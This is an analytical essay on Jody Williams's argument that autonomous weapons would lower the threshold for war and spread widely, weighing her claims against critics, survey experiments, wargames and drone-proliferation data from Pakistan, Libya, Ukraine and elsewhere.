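# Jody Williams's argument that autonomous weapons would make war easier to start and set off an arms race

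## What Williams argues and the examples she uses

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots". Jody Williams, an American activist who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, wants a treaty to ban them. Her objection is partly moral, but she also makes a strategic argument that governments with these weapons would go to war more easily, the weapons would spread widely, and a new arms race would begin.

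Williams began working on weapons in late 1991, when an American veterans' foundation and a German relief organisation asked her to build a coalition against landmines, as she recalled in Speakers Corner's *Is Peace an Unattainable Dream?* (2020). Governments agreed on a landmine treaty in 1997. Her interest in autonomous weapons began with an article she was writing about drones, by which she means uncrewed aircraft that strike on a human operator's orders. In a 2014 conversation, published as Nobel Prize Outreach's *Jody Williams*, she said that her reading for the article had shown her where the technology was heading, and that this scared her more than nuclear weapons did. She discussed it with her husband, Steve Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch. Nine organisations met in New York in October 2012 and agreed to work together, she wrote in Vice's *The Inevitabilities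 of Killer Robots*, an undated article from about 2015. Their Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013. Now called Stop Killer Robots, it has more than 270 member organisations in over 70 countries, according to its 2025 statement to the UN General Assembly.

Williams has had to explain many times that a drone is not a killer robot. In November 2012, in Democracy Now!'s *Killer Robots*, she called the drone a "precursor". She drew the contrast more fully in 2015, in Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. A drone may fly thousands of miles by itself, but somebody at a base looks at a screen, judges that a person is an enemy and presses the button. If engineers instead program the aircraft to find and attack targets by itself after take-off, it becomes an autonomous weapon. In her interview with Mitra (2016), *'Machines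 can't make life & death decisions'*, she called this distinction a working definition and acknowledged complexities. One is the defensive system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than any person could react. Williams treated such systems as a separate case, but she was uneasy about them because, she said, weapons built for defence are too often used in attacks.

Williams's moral objection is that machines should not decide who dies. She makes this case at greatest length in *Killer Robots: A Third Revolution in Warfare?*, an undated article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, written after April 2019. She argues that machines lack empathy and compassion, that they would have difficulty telling civilians from combatants, and that nobody could say who should answer for crimes committed using them. Her strategic argument is about the weapon's effect on the government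 that owns it rather than on its victims, and it does not depend on the machine making mistakes. An autonomous weapon that never hit a civilian would still spare its owner's soldiers, and its accuracy might make it more tempting to use.

Williams tends to mix the two objections. When Mitra asked for her objections, she raised the laws of war, morality, unpredictability and hacking before the danger that wars would be easier to start. She has made her strategic argument in pieces, often a sentence or two at a time, across a decade of essays and interviews.

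### Why war would become easier to start

The first step in Williams's argument is that governments would go to war more readily if they did not have to risk their own soldiers' lives. On Democracy Now! in 2012, she asked "how much easier will it be for this country to go to war" when American soldiers no longer have to face death on the battlefield. In April 2016 she told Mitra that autonomous weapons would make the threshold for going to war much lower, because a government would not have to worry about "dead bodies coming to upset your public". The threshold for war is how much a government must expect to gain, or how strongly it must be provoked, before it will use force. She reasons that governments hesitate to send troops because they expect some to die and the public to turn against them when that happens. Using machines instead would remove the deaths and therefore the hesitation.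 She assumes, without defending either point, that voters mind their own side's deaths enough to resist a war and that governments listen to them. Both assumptions are more plausible for the United States, the country she mostly has in mind, than for a dictatorship.

In her long essay on drones, *Borderless Battlefield* (2011), Williams quoted an earlier version of this argument by Edward Barrett, research director of an ethics centre at the US Naval Academy. Barrett had testified to a congressional subcommittee on 23 March 2010, at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Rise of the Drones* (2011). He started from just war theory, the tradition of ethics that sets conditions for a permissible war. Two of these conditions are that war must be the last resort and that its harms must be in proportion to what it can achieve. He argued that unmanned systems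 reduce the expected losses from fighting, so war more often passes the test of proportionality. A government may then try less hard to find a peaceful solution and may fight an avoidable war, which would be unjust. Barrett added that less visible weapons could help officials bypass the legitimate authority for going to war.

Barrett was discussing unmanned systems of all kinds, most of them remotely controlled, and his conclusion was much milder than hers. He said that cheaper war also lets states pursue just causes more readily, and that a society has a duty to avoid unnecessary risks to its own soldiers. He asked for better information and monitoring for officials who make national security decisions. He worried separately about whether autonomous strike weapons would recognise civilians and who would be to blame for errors. For those weapons, he advised going slowly, starting with non-lethal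 ones and giving humans a means to override the machine. Williams reported his request for monitoring accurately, but wrote that it did not go far enough for fully autonomous weapons and that states should ban them outright.

Williams drew a second link between autonomous weapons and easier war in the Georgetown article. Drone pilots suffer from their work, she wrote, and many leave. She cited four former pilots who criticized the US military's reliance on drones in an interview. One called an operation he had taken part in "cowardly murder"; another learned after leaving that the strikes he took part in had killed 1,626 people. Autonomous drones would not need pilots, so a government would no longer be restrained by the difficulty of keeping them or the risk that one describes the work in public.

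This is hard to reconcile with Williams's 2011 essay, which objected that drone operators felt too little. She described a man who watches his missiles pulverise a target and then goes home to dinner with his family, and she quoted a warning about a "PlayStation mentality" from Hina Shamsi and Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of extrajudicial executions. Her later account of distressed operators has some support from the 2010 hearing, where the subcommittee's chairman, John Tierney, said that pilots of unmanned aircraft were showing as much combat stress as traditional pilots, or more. Each description probably fits some operators. But operators' distress can restrain a government only if it affects policy, and Williams gives no case in which resignations or interviews cut short a campaign of strikes.

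Secrecy is the third link in the argument, because citizens cannot object to a use of force they do not know about, however many or few soldiers it puts at risk. The main source for this point is the 2011 essay. At the time, the US military flew drones openly in Afghanistan and Iraq, while the CIA flew them covertly elsewhere and did not disclose how it chose targets or whom it had killed. Williams quoted a *New York Times* report that contrasted the troop build-up in Afghanistan, which followed months of debate, with the American campaign in Yemen, which began without notice and was never confirmed by officials. The report also mentioned critics who feared that turning the CIA into a paramilitary force could lower the threshold for later operations.

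It is less clear how far the weapon is to blame for the secrecy. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor who thought the strikes lawful, told the 2010 hearing that the discussion of drone technology had a discussion of the CIA and covert force just beneath it. The report that Williams quoted also described special forces and private contractors fighting in secret, which shows that covert war doesn't require unmanned weapons. Autonomy would still make secrecy somewhat easier, because every human operator is a possible witness.

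### Drone strikes in Pakistan

Her fullest example is the CIA's campaign in Pakistan. The United States was not at war with Pakistan, "depending on how you define it", as Williams put it. She took her figures from the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank. In a note she also gave a slightly different count from the *Long War Journal*, a project of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

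| Period | Strikes, New America Foundation | Strikes, *Long War Journal* |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | 9 | 10 |
| 2008 | 33 | 35 |
| 2009 | 53 | 53 |
| 2010 | 118 | 117 |
| 2011, to 24 January (*Long War Journal*: to 23 January) | 9 | 9 |

Williams pointed out that the first column adds up to 222, while the foundation's website gave the total as 218. On either count, the United States carried out more strikes in 2010 than in the previous six years combined. Barack Obama authorised more strikes in his first year as president than George W. Bush did in his whole presidency, and Obama's first two came on his third day in office.

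Peter W. Singer of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, had raised the political question at the 2010 hearing. He counted 119 known US strikes in Pakistan, about three times the number made with manned bombers in the opening round of the Kosovo war, and said Congress had not debated whether to authorise them. Singer wondered whether this was because the CIA was in charge or because the public saw the strikes as requiring no sacrifice. Williams's argument depends on the public's view being at least part of the reason. The CIA explanation would point instead to a fault in how Congress oversees the agency.

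One episode in the essay seems to support Williams's argument better than the totals do. The United States made about sixteen strikes trying to kill Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, before it succeeded on 5 August 2009. The strikes killed between 207 and 321 other people, depending on which press accounts one believes. Williams presents the episode as disproportionate killing, but it also bears on restraint, because a failed strike put no American pilot in danger and so there was little to stop the next attempt.

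The numbers don't show what caused the increase. American troops were fighting just across the border in Afghanistan, and the essay itself quotes Bruce Riedel, a counterterrorism expert at Brookings, as saying the strikes had come to serve that war by weakening the enemy's sanctuary. Crewed aircraft might have carried out some of the strikes if drones had not been available. Carrying out more strikes in a conflict already under way is also different from deciding to start a war.

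Every one of these drones had a human operator, so Pakistan supports a conclusion about autonomous weapons only by analogy. Drones took pilots out of danger, and the government used force more often and with little debate. By analogy, autonomous weapons should extend this pattern because they remove the operator as well. But drones had already removed the risk to pilots, so replacing their operators with software would save no more lives in the air. For the analogy to show that autonomy itself is dangerous, the added danger has to come from something else. It could come from losing operators who might quit or speak out, or from replacing soldiers on the ground, where remote control has so far kept far fewer of them out of danger. The Nobel Women's Initiative, the organisation of women laureates that Williams chairs, seems to have the second possibility in mind. Its profile of her warns that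 replacing human troops could make the decision to go to war easier.

### Spread and a new arms race

Williams's claim about proliferation, the spread of a weapon to more states and armed groups, is brief. She told Mitra that if autonomous weapons are built "they will proliferate", and she offered as precedent the lethal drones that by her count 40 nations already had. The 2011 essay says that American manufacturers, eager for foreign customers, were pressing for changes to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments that limits exports of drones. Much of the essay's material on proliferation comes from Singer, including his comparison of current drones to the Model T Ford, the first mass-market car, with far more capable machines to follow. Singer also supplied the figure that private companies did 75% of the maintenance and weapons loading for systems like the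 Predator, which appears in his written testimony, Brookings' *Unmanned systems and robotic warfare*. Williams used it to argue that profit-seeking firms already had too large a part in the business.

The last and most original step in Williams's argument concerns "military necessity", the claim armies use to justify new weapons by saying they cannot do without them. In the Vice article, Williams argued that fielding autonomous weapons would create the very need that is supposed to justify them. No military had yet fielded such weapons, so none needed them to keep up with another. Once one country fields them, its rivals can say with some truth that they need them too, and the first country will then need better ones, which leads to an arms race.

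Williams had found this reasoning within the industry. The 2011 essay quotes two officials of Booz Allen Hamilton, a defence contractor, who wrote in 2008 that the US military had little choice but to pursue robots. They mentioned soldiers' lives and the advantages of moving first, and added that "allowing any other military power to get there first would be unacceptable". Russian or Chinese generals could make the same argument. This is also why Williams wanted a ban before the weapons reached the market, and why she objected so strongly to people who called them inevitable. Williams (2015) complained in *Killer robots are not "inevitable"* that the word is meant to persuade people that resistance is pointless.

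The argument about necessity has a gap. An army may want an autonomous weapon for reasons unrelated to a rival's autonomous weapons, for instance because the enemy is jamming the radio links to its drones. In the Vice article, Williams answered that the real "need" is continued military dominance, which she did not accept as a need. That answer will persuade readers who share her view of American power, but it is less convincing in the case of a small country under attack.

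Her premise that nobody had fielded the weapons is also out of date. In March 2019 she and other activists warned in Berlin that deployment could be three or four years away, according to Reuters' *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban killer robots* (2019). By May 2025 her own campaign no longer regarded autonomous weapons as a future problem and cited reports of systems in use with "concerning levels of autonomy", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA meeting on autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

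### Swarms, gunpowder and the police

Three further examples recur in her interviews and articles. The first is a battle between two swarms, which are large groups of uncrewed weapons that coordinate with one another during an attack. In the version she gave Mitra, the United States and Russia have each programmed a swarm of autonomous jets. Neither country will tell the other how its jets behave, so nobody can predict what happens when they meet, and someone might also hack them. In the Georgetown article, one commander attacks with a swarm, the other responds with another, and the fighting escalates out of control, perhaps to the use of nuclear weapons. This worry is about escalation after fighting has begun, so it would apply even if governments were as reluctant as ever to go to war.

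To convey how large a change she expects, Williams told Speakers Corner in 2020 that gunpowder was the first revolution in warfare, nuclear weapons were the second, and killer robots would be the third. The first two suggest different outcomes for proliferation, since gunpowder reached practically every army in the world while nuclear weapons have reached only a handful.

Williams also warns that autonomous weapons could spread from a country's army to its police. In the Vice article she pointed to North Dakota, which had recently allowed its police to arm drones with tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets, and asked what would come next. The Georgetown article adds border forces, and authoritarian governments that want to suppress protest. The North Dakota law concerned "less than lethal" weapons on drones, so here too Williams is arguing from what governments have done with an earlier machine.

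Williams's latest dated statement on the subject seems to be a 2021 interview. IPS published excerpts that April in *World Moving Towards a Devastating Marriage of Artificial Intelligence & Weapons of War*, and Common Dreams (2021) dates the original to March. In the interview she named killer robots and the modernisation of nuclear weapons as the biggest threats to peace, but did not add to her strategic argument. Searches found no statements from 2022 to 2026, so her argument does not address the war in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022.

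## Whether sparing soldiers makes war easier to start

Before Williams's campaign existed, people already worried that keeping soldiers safer would lead to more wars, and most critics of the idea were responding to other people. The philosopher Bradley Strawser discussed it in "Moral Predators", his 2010 defence of drones. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman wrote against the campaign for a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), as they confirmed in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, but their notes on the threshold for war cite *The Economist*, a British defence ministry paper and scholars such as Singer, not Williams.

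Her colleague Steve Goose got a more direct reply in a 2015 exchange in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Goose wrote that leaders would resort to war more readily if they worried less about losing soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote the opposing article, *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, subtitled "Counterpoint", which discussed protecting civilians and did not mention the threshold for war. Arkin lists a lower threshold among the objections to military robots in two other articles. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* he says there are good answers elsewhere in his writings, and in *Ethical Robots in Warfare* he says that some of the objections are not unique to robots, without saying which.

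### An illustration

Invented numbers help show what the claim assumes. Suppose a leader wants something worth 10 and has a 60% chance of winning it by war. The war is then worth 6 to the leader, who will fight only if its downsides add up to less than that. These include dead soldiers, money spent and foreign anger, all measured by how much the leader minds them.

| Who has the machines | Expected gain | Cost | Decision |
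|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% of 10 = 6 | 8 | Stay out |
| The attacker only | 60% of 10 = 6 | 4 | Attack |
| Both sides | 30% of 10 = 3 | 4 | Stay out |

If machines halve the expected losses, a war the leader would have avoided becomes worth starting. If the enemy has the same machines and the chance of victory falls to 30%, the leader stays out again. The claim is therefore strongest when only one side has the weapons, as the United States did over Pakistan. Williams's prediction that the weapons will spread partly works against her prediction that they will make war easier to start, because a state's advantage shrinks as its enemies catch up.

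The chance of victory may not fall enough to make the leader as cautious as before. If victory is worth 10 and the expected losses are 8, the leader attacks only when the chance of victory is above 80%. Reducing the losses to 4 lowers that threshold to 40%. If the enemy's machines had cut the chance to 45% instead of 30%, the leader would still have attacked, even though 45% was well below the original threshold.

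For a dictator who doesn't mind losing soldiers, the machines would barely lower the cost from 8, and the decision would stay the same.

### Is it wrong to leave soldiers at risk?

Anderson and Waxman make a moral objection that would hold even if the claim were true. They write that giving up a weapon that could protect soldiers or foreign civilians, for fear that leaders would then fight too often, amounts to holding the endangered people "as hostages, mere means to pressure political leaders". The objection is strongest once a war has begun, because a soldier who dies clearing a building that a machine could have cleared has died partly so that politicians would feel the losses of war.

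David Cortright, a peace scholar, had faced a similar charge a year earlier in a debate about drones. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), he said it was a misreading to claim that he objected to keeping soldiers safer. His concern was that drones might weaken the moral and political constraints on using force. That fairly describes his motive, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. On this view, danger to soldiers helps restrain leaders, so anyone who wants to keep that restraint has to accept some of the danger.

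A better reply is that the restraint, if it works, mostly protects people in the country that would otherwise have been attacked. Armies already ask soldiers to accept danger to protect foreign civilians, and this isn't normally called hostage-taking. Arkin himself notes that soldiers are trained to take on such risk. But a soldier who goes without a machine so that some future president will hesitate can't see whom the risk protects, as a soldier who holds fire to spare a family can, and the benefit may never come.

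Strawser's answer depends on this uncertainty. He relies on a principle of unnecessary risk, under which it is wrong to order people to take deadly risks that their task does not require. He grants that drones could make war easier to start and an unjust war more likely. But in a passage quoted in the blog post *The Morality of Killing* (2012), he argues that such predictions "cannot be the basis for demanding an intentional violation" of the principle while so little is known.

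The blogger replied that Strawser assumes governments would carry out the same military actions whatever technology they had. The disagreement seems to depend on this assumption. If an operation will happen anyway, the choice is between sending a soldier and sending a machine, and Strawser is right that the machine is better. But if the government would attempt the operation only because a machine can spare its soldiers, the alternative is to do nothing, which puts no soldier at risk either. A country fighting off an invasion would fight with or without machines, whereas a president considering a raid on a distant group may well order it only because machines are available.

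Opponents of a ban also cannot easily cite Strawser for support. According to *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), he defended only weapons with a human operator or supervisor. He thought states could keep using drones while banning the development of fully autonomous weapons, and he recommended that Western nations do so.

### Every weapon that protects its user

Anderson and Waxman also object that the worry isn't special to autonomous weapons. Critics had already raised it against drones and, before that, high-altitude bombing. It would apply to anything that makes war less dangerous for one's own forces or for civilians, and people don't usually regard such improvements as a moral problem. According to the 2024 review, Strawser similarly answers that any state with better technology will use it to improve its chances.

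They are right that the claim is general, but it can matter more in some cases than in others. Body armour saves some soldiers, but a leader who sends soldiers abroad in it still expects some of them to die. In the illustration above, armour that cut the cost of war from 8 to 7 would not change the decision, while machines that cut it to 4 would. So the claim could be true of body armour but hardly matter there, and still matter a good deal for weapons that let an army stay at home.

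The objection is stronger when autonomous weapons are compared with drones, which already keep their pilots out of danger. Someone who would ban autonomous aircraft for making war too safe has to explain why drones should remain legal. Williams's argument is more convincing for machines that replace soldiers on land.

In his reply to Goose, Arkin recommends limits on autonomous weapons that bear on this question, though he doesn't offer them as an answer to it. He would restrict the weapons to narrow tasks such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter. He would use them in wars between states, not against insurgents, and alongside soldiers rather than in their place. An army that followed this advice would still have people in danger, so its government would keep much of its reason to hesitate before going to war. But a government that wants the weapons in order to avoid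 casualties has an obvious motive to use them in place of soldiers.

The rest of Arkin's case assumes that a war is already under way. He thinks robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, partly because a robot need not shoot first to protect itself. In the article on non-combatants, he writes that this argument "only applies when human restraint fails once again". Even if the argument is entirely correct, it does not settle how often restraint will fail. He also supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards, so his position is closer to the campaign's than the format of the exchange suggests.

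Better conduct in war has to be weighed against more frequent war. A commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* argued that a lower threshold for conflict does not necessarily mean more harm overall. The commenter doubted that history shows people becoming much more willing to fight as weapons become more precise, and expected any such effect to be small compared with the number of lives saved. The net result depends on the size of both effects. If precise weapons halve the civilian deaths per attack, total civilian deaths fall by a quarter when governments attack 50% more often, but rise by half when they attack three times as often.

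### Wars that should be fought

Weapons that spare soldiers also make justified wars easier to start, as Barrett had told Congress. Anderson and Waxman develop the point, arguing that force is sometimes needed to stop aggression or atrocities and that such weapons may make possible action that is "desirable—even morally imperative". They also question whether there is an "optimal" amount of force when two sides want incompatible things. If there isn't, it is hard to say that a new weapon would lead to too much force.

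This shows that a lower threshold for war isn't bad in itself. Whether it would do more good than harm depends on which wars it added. These would be wars that leaders had previously thought not worth their soldiers' lives. Some would be fought to stop massacres in countries where the intervening government has few interests. Such a government has little to gain for itself, so fear of casualties can easily keep it from acting. Others would be attacks on weak neighbours for a modest advantage, which fear of casualties also prevents.

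Cortright believed that just war standards, applied honestly, would rule out most of the wars that political leaders call just. If he is right, most of the added wars would probably be bad ones. Anderson and Waxman don't estimate what share would be bad, so their objection is a stronger reason for caution about Williams's conclusion than for supporting the weapons.

Their last objection is that trying to reduce war by controlling weapons is "the tail wagging the dog", because law, politics, diplomacy and the nature of the threat matter much more. Williams could accept this and still say that, when those factors are equal, making soldiers safer makes war more likely. But if the effect is very small, it is a weak reason for a treaty, and reasoning alone can't settle how large it is.

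### Starting a limited strike

Most of the experiments concern drones and public opinion. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), a report for the US Army War College, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke set out to test whether having less to lose in a conflict encourages war. Their later book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, observed that arguments on the subject had rested largely on anecdote. They used survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story and compare the answers. People supported drone attacks more than attacks by ground troops, as Williams's argument predicts.

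Later work casts doubt on the result. Leaders may choose drones for the missions most dangerous to soldiers, so people who read about a drone strike may picture a different conflict from people who read about a ground attack. Their answers could then differ because of the conflict they imagined rather than the weapon. Another team repeated and extended Walsh and Schulzke's design in three survey experiments, telling people that the weather had decided whether drones or troops were used. Support for military action was then the same for both.

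This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the claim, that people approve of an attack because no soldier will die in it, but less of a problem for the prediction that governments will find it easier to win support for drone strikes. Real governments don't choose their weapons according to the weather. If voters assume that a government has good reason to use drones, it may still gain support by choosing them, though for a different reason from the one Williams gives.

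Four surveys in Italy, Poland and Germany, with 5,485 respondents in total, had similar results. People preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations, and telling them that drones reduced the physical risk to their own country's service members made no significant difference to that preference. Raising ethical and moral concerns reduced support for the strikes. Respondents may already have known that drones have no crew, which could explain why the information about risk made no significant difference. Walsh had warned in The American Prospect that existing polls measured only whether people supported drones, so they were little help in finding out why.

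All this evidence is about public opinion, which leaders don't always follow. A president can refuse a strike that voters would have supported, or order one in secret.

### Escalating a fight

The experiments on escalation, the step-by-step growth of violence in a confrontation, favour the critics more clearly. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts half of Williams's claim. In *Wargame of Drones* (2018), he argues that states use force more often when drones replace crewed aircraft, but that drones also help keep a crisis from getting worse.

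To test the part about escalation, Lin-Greenberg ran pairs of nearly identical wargames with national security professionals, a method he described in War on the Rocks. In each game, an enemy had shot down one of the team's aircraft. Some teams learned that it was a drone and others that it had a crew. The teams that lost a drone escalated less. Lin-Greenberg checked the result with a survey experiment. His explanation is that a government finds it easier to hold back when it has no dead crew to avenge.

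Something like this may have happened on 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, at a time of high tension, but no war followed. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes this to the aircraft being a drone, because it is much harder to start a war over lost equipment than over a death. One incident can't confirm this explanation, because nobody knows what the United States would have done if the aircraft had carried a crew.

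The wargames also suggest that leaders sometimes want their own people at risk. When teams could choose between a B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed aircraft, some picked the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Many asked to send both. If a threat is more convincing when it puts the sender's own people in danger, a government making one has some reason not to rely on machines alone.

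These results have two limits. First, *Military Times* asked whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond in the same way. Second, the main comparison concerns a side that has lost an aircraft. A side whose people have died in a drone strike has deaths to avenge, just as it would if the aircraft had a pilot, so the restraint Lin-Greenberg found may be missing on the side that was attacked.

### Starting a war

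None of these experiments put people in the position of a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war. The evidence about strikes may not apply to wars, because wars usually involve tasks that aircraft cannot do. Anderson and Waxman wrote in 2013 that nobody seriously expected machines to replace humans on the battlefield completely, and that many missions would always require people on the ground. A government that wants to take and hold a city will still expect to lose soldiers. So the threshold for war should fall less than the threshold for a single strike, unless machines take over most of the ground fighting.

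Some conflicts lie in between, such as NATO's 2011 operation in Libya. The US military launched 145 drone strikes during that operation, according to an essay in the same Cato Unbound debate. A government can take part in such a war mostly from the air and risk few of its own people, although NATO's crewed aircraft had already made that possible.

Strikes can also grow into wars that nobody chose at the start. Lin-Greenberg's two findings have opposite effects on the number of these wars. If drones doubled the number of armed confrontations and halved the chance that each became a war, the number of wars would stay the same. His wargames show that drones lower that chance, but they can't measure the size of either change in the real world.

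No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated these tests with autonomous weapons. Part of the drone evidence should apply to them, since a destroyed autonomous aircraft also has no crew to avenge. Other parts may not, because when a drone kills someone, the victim's government knows that a person ordered the strike. After an attack by an autonomous weapon, the owner could say that the machine made a mistake. The other side might accept this and hold back, or it might think the owner is lying. An owner who expected the excuse to work would have one more reason to risk an attack.

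## Whether the weapons would spread to more states and armed groups

Williams based her prediction that autonomous weapons would spread mainly on the fact that drones had already spread. In 2011 she wrote that the United States and Israel dominated the field but "well over forty other countries" were developing, producing or acquiring drones. She also quoted Singer's forecast that two-thirds of the world's investment in uncrewed aircraft in 2010 would come from countries other than the United States. Later in the essay she restated the forecast as fact.

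Williams told Mitra in 2016 that 40 nations had lethal drones, which was much too high. Two months earlier, Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016) had put the number at ten or slightly more. Williams may have carried her figure over from the 2011 essay, where the count covered drones of every kind, including unarmed ones and ones still being designed.

Her figure would have been too low ten years later. The November 2026 update of Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) lists 54 states with larger, reusable armed drones such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. A few entries are doubtful. Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its Chinese drones from service, and Turkish forces may be flying the drones in Somalia. The list leaves out drones that destroy themselves when they attack. The Australian Army Research Centre gives a higher total of 118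 countries with armed drones, presumably because it includes smaller types.

Williams wrote much less about non-state groups than about states. Her essay mentions that Hezbollah flew a surveillance drone over Israel in November 2004. It also reports that Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, wanted to help friendly countries get drones, although he worried about terrorists obtaining them. She spoke only of nations with Mitra.

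### How drones spread

Williams had pointed to American manufacturers' lobbying against export limits, but other countries have been more important sellers. Drone Wars UK reports that 24 states have got their first armed drones from Turkey since the beginning of 2021. Crisis Group estimates that a Turkish TB2 costs around $5 million and an American Reaper about $20 million, so a buyer can better afford to lose a TB2.

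Sales to Africa show the same shift. Small Wars Journal (2026) counted 1,959 drones bought there, more than half of them since 2020. China supplied 587, Israel 325 and Turkey 291. The United States supplied 247, but only 29 of those came after 2020, which the journal attributes to tighter export controls and political constraints.

American restraint limited American sales but did not stop armed drones from spreading. CNAS, a Washington think tank, concludes that the United States should relax its limits for close partners, since buyers can find comparable drones elsewhere. Someone who shares Williams's views could conclude instead that limits have to bind every seller. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, points out that no limits of that kind exist for armed drones.

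Export rules matter less to groups that build their own weapons. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) found that armed groups in Myanmar had adopted drones quickly because commercial parts were easy to buy, technical knowledge was freely available, and fighters shared what they learned about improvised production.

Autonomy could in principle spread more easily than the aircraft, because much of it is software. A government with a working targeting program can copy it onto thousands of drones, and so could a thief or a customer. They would still need suitable cameras and processors, and somebody would have to check that the program recognised the right targets in local conditions, but these are smaller obstacles than building an aircraft industry.

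### The sceptics' case

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that counting drones is the wrong way to measure the spread of drone warfare. Their academic article *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) questioned the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. Their *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016) reported that a single advanced drone such as a Reaper needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. It also needs satellites to carry its signals, command centres to process the data it collects, and usually other aircraft to act on the information. In The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), they compared counting a country's drones to counting its trains without asking how much track it has.

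They claimed that only the richest and most advanced countries could use drones well enough to change the balance of military power. A list of 54 owners doesn't refute that, because they did not deny that drones would keep spreading.

Their example of Turkey was soon outdated, though. They wrote in May 2016 that Turkey had not managed to build its own version of the Predator, the older American drone. According to Drone Wars UK, the Turkish army had received its first six Turkish-made TB2 drones two months earlier, and by September it was using them against Kurdish fighters.

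The Gillis' point about support has held up better, and the civil war in Libya illustrates it. At the end of 2019 the government in Tripoli had Turkish TB2 drones, but forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar easily shot them down. Turkey then sent frigates, air defences, jamming equipment and military advisers. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described how, with this protection, the drones helped to drive Haftar's forces out of western Libya. The drones had achieved little without such support, but Tripoli did not have to build it because Turkey supplied it. A poor state can sometimes get round the obstacles the Gillis described by finding a patron, although the patron then has some say in how the drones are used.

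Michael Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined six possible uses of the drones of the time in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016). They expected little effect on wars between states, because drones that fly low and slowly are easy to shoot down. Drones might even calm some border disputes by making surprise attacks harder. They saw more danger inside countries, because a ruler who wants to fire on protesters needs many willing soldiers, whereas a few loyal people can operate drones. That gives some support to Williams's worry about police use.

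Horowitz and his colleagues also thought drones would suit militants, who could strike as precisely as a suicide bomber without losing anyone. The Gillis had written that mortars and car bombs were much better value for such groups. The evidence since then clearly favours Horowitz's team on this point.

### Armed groups

ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, reports in its review *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state groups had used drones in attacks at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The Danish Institute for International Studies counts only a little over 65 groups that possess drones, according to Swissinfo. The counts probably differ because the two organisations define groups differently, as ACLED includes gangs and local militias.

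The rise in drone attacks is easier to establish than their total number. In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry's figures for the same years are 0, 61 and 333. In January 2024, UNIDIR's *The Use of Uncrewed Aerial Systems by Non-State Armed Groups* (2024) described African groups as using drones for reconnaissance and propaganda but not yet for strikes. Analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks by African insurgents in 2025, almost three times the 2024 number, according to ADF Magazine.

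Drones have spread fastest among armed groups, the users Williams said least about. This strengthens her claim that autonomous weapons would spread, but it fits less well with her claim that they would make war easier to start, because most of these groups were already fighting and do not answer to voters.

### The test in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine supports the sceptics on large drones. Ukraine used its TB2s heavily against the advancing Russians in the first months of the invasion, but much less by the summer of 2022, and observers verified the loss of at least eight. When some people urged the United States to send Reapers, American officials and Ukrainian pilots replied that Russian air defences would shoot them down. Small Wars Journal reports that the United States has since lost more than 70 Predators and Reapers to the Houthis in Yemen and to Iran, although both had limited air defences.

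The argument that drones cannot survive air defences applies much less to small drones, because they are cheap to replace and their owners expect to lose them. Ukraine has imported or made large numbers of these, including ones that a pilot steers into a target through a video headset. Horowitz and his colleagues had allowed for this by limiting their conclusions to the drones of 2016 and naming swarms as something that might change those conclusions.

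Ukraine still needed a network, as the Gillis would have expected, but a much cheaper kind. Its Delta system shares battlefield information with junior soldiers through an ordinary web browser, and commercial satellite internet such as Starlink carries the data, as IISS (2026) explains. Ukraine also has many engineers and rich allies, so its success doesn't show that any poor country could do the same. The groups in Myanmar and Colombia manage with fewer resources, though they are fighting on a smaller scale.

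### Whether autonomy has spread too

Nearly all the drones counted so far have a human operator who chooses the target. There is much less evidence on autonomous weapons, partly because people disagree about which machines qualify.

The Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s, fits the definition of an autonomous weapon used here. After launch it can circle for up to nine hours, searching for signals from air-defence radars, and it dives onto any it finds. A human chooses the area and the time, but the machine selects the radar. The UN panel listed a Harpy among the weapons sent to the Tripoli government's side in breach of the arms embargo, without naming the supplier. At least one kind of autonomous weapon has therefore reached a civil war, though not the kind Williams fears, which targets people.

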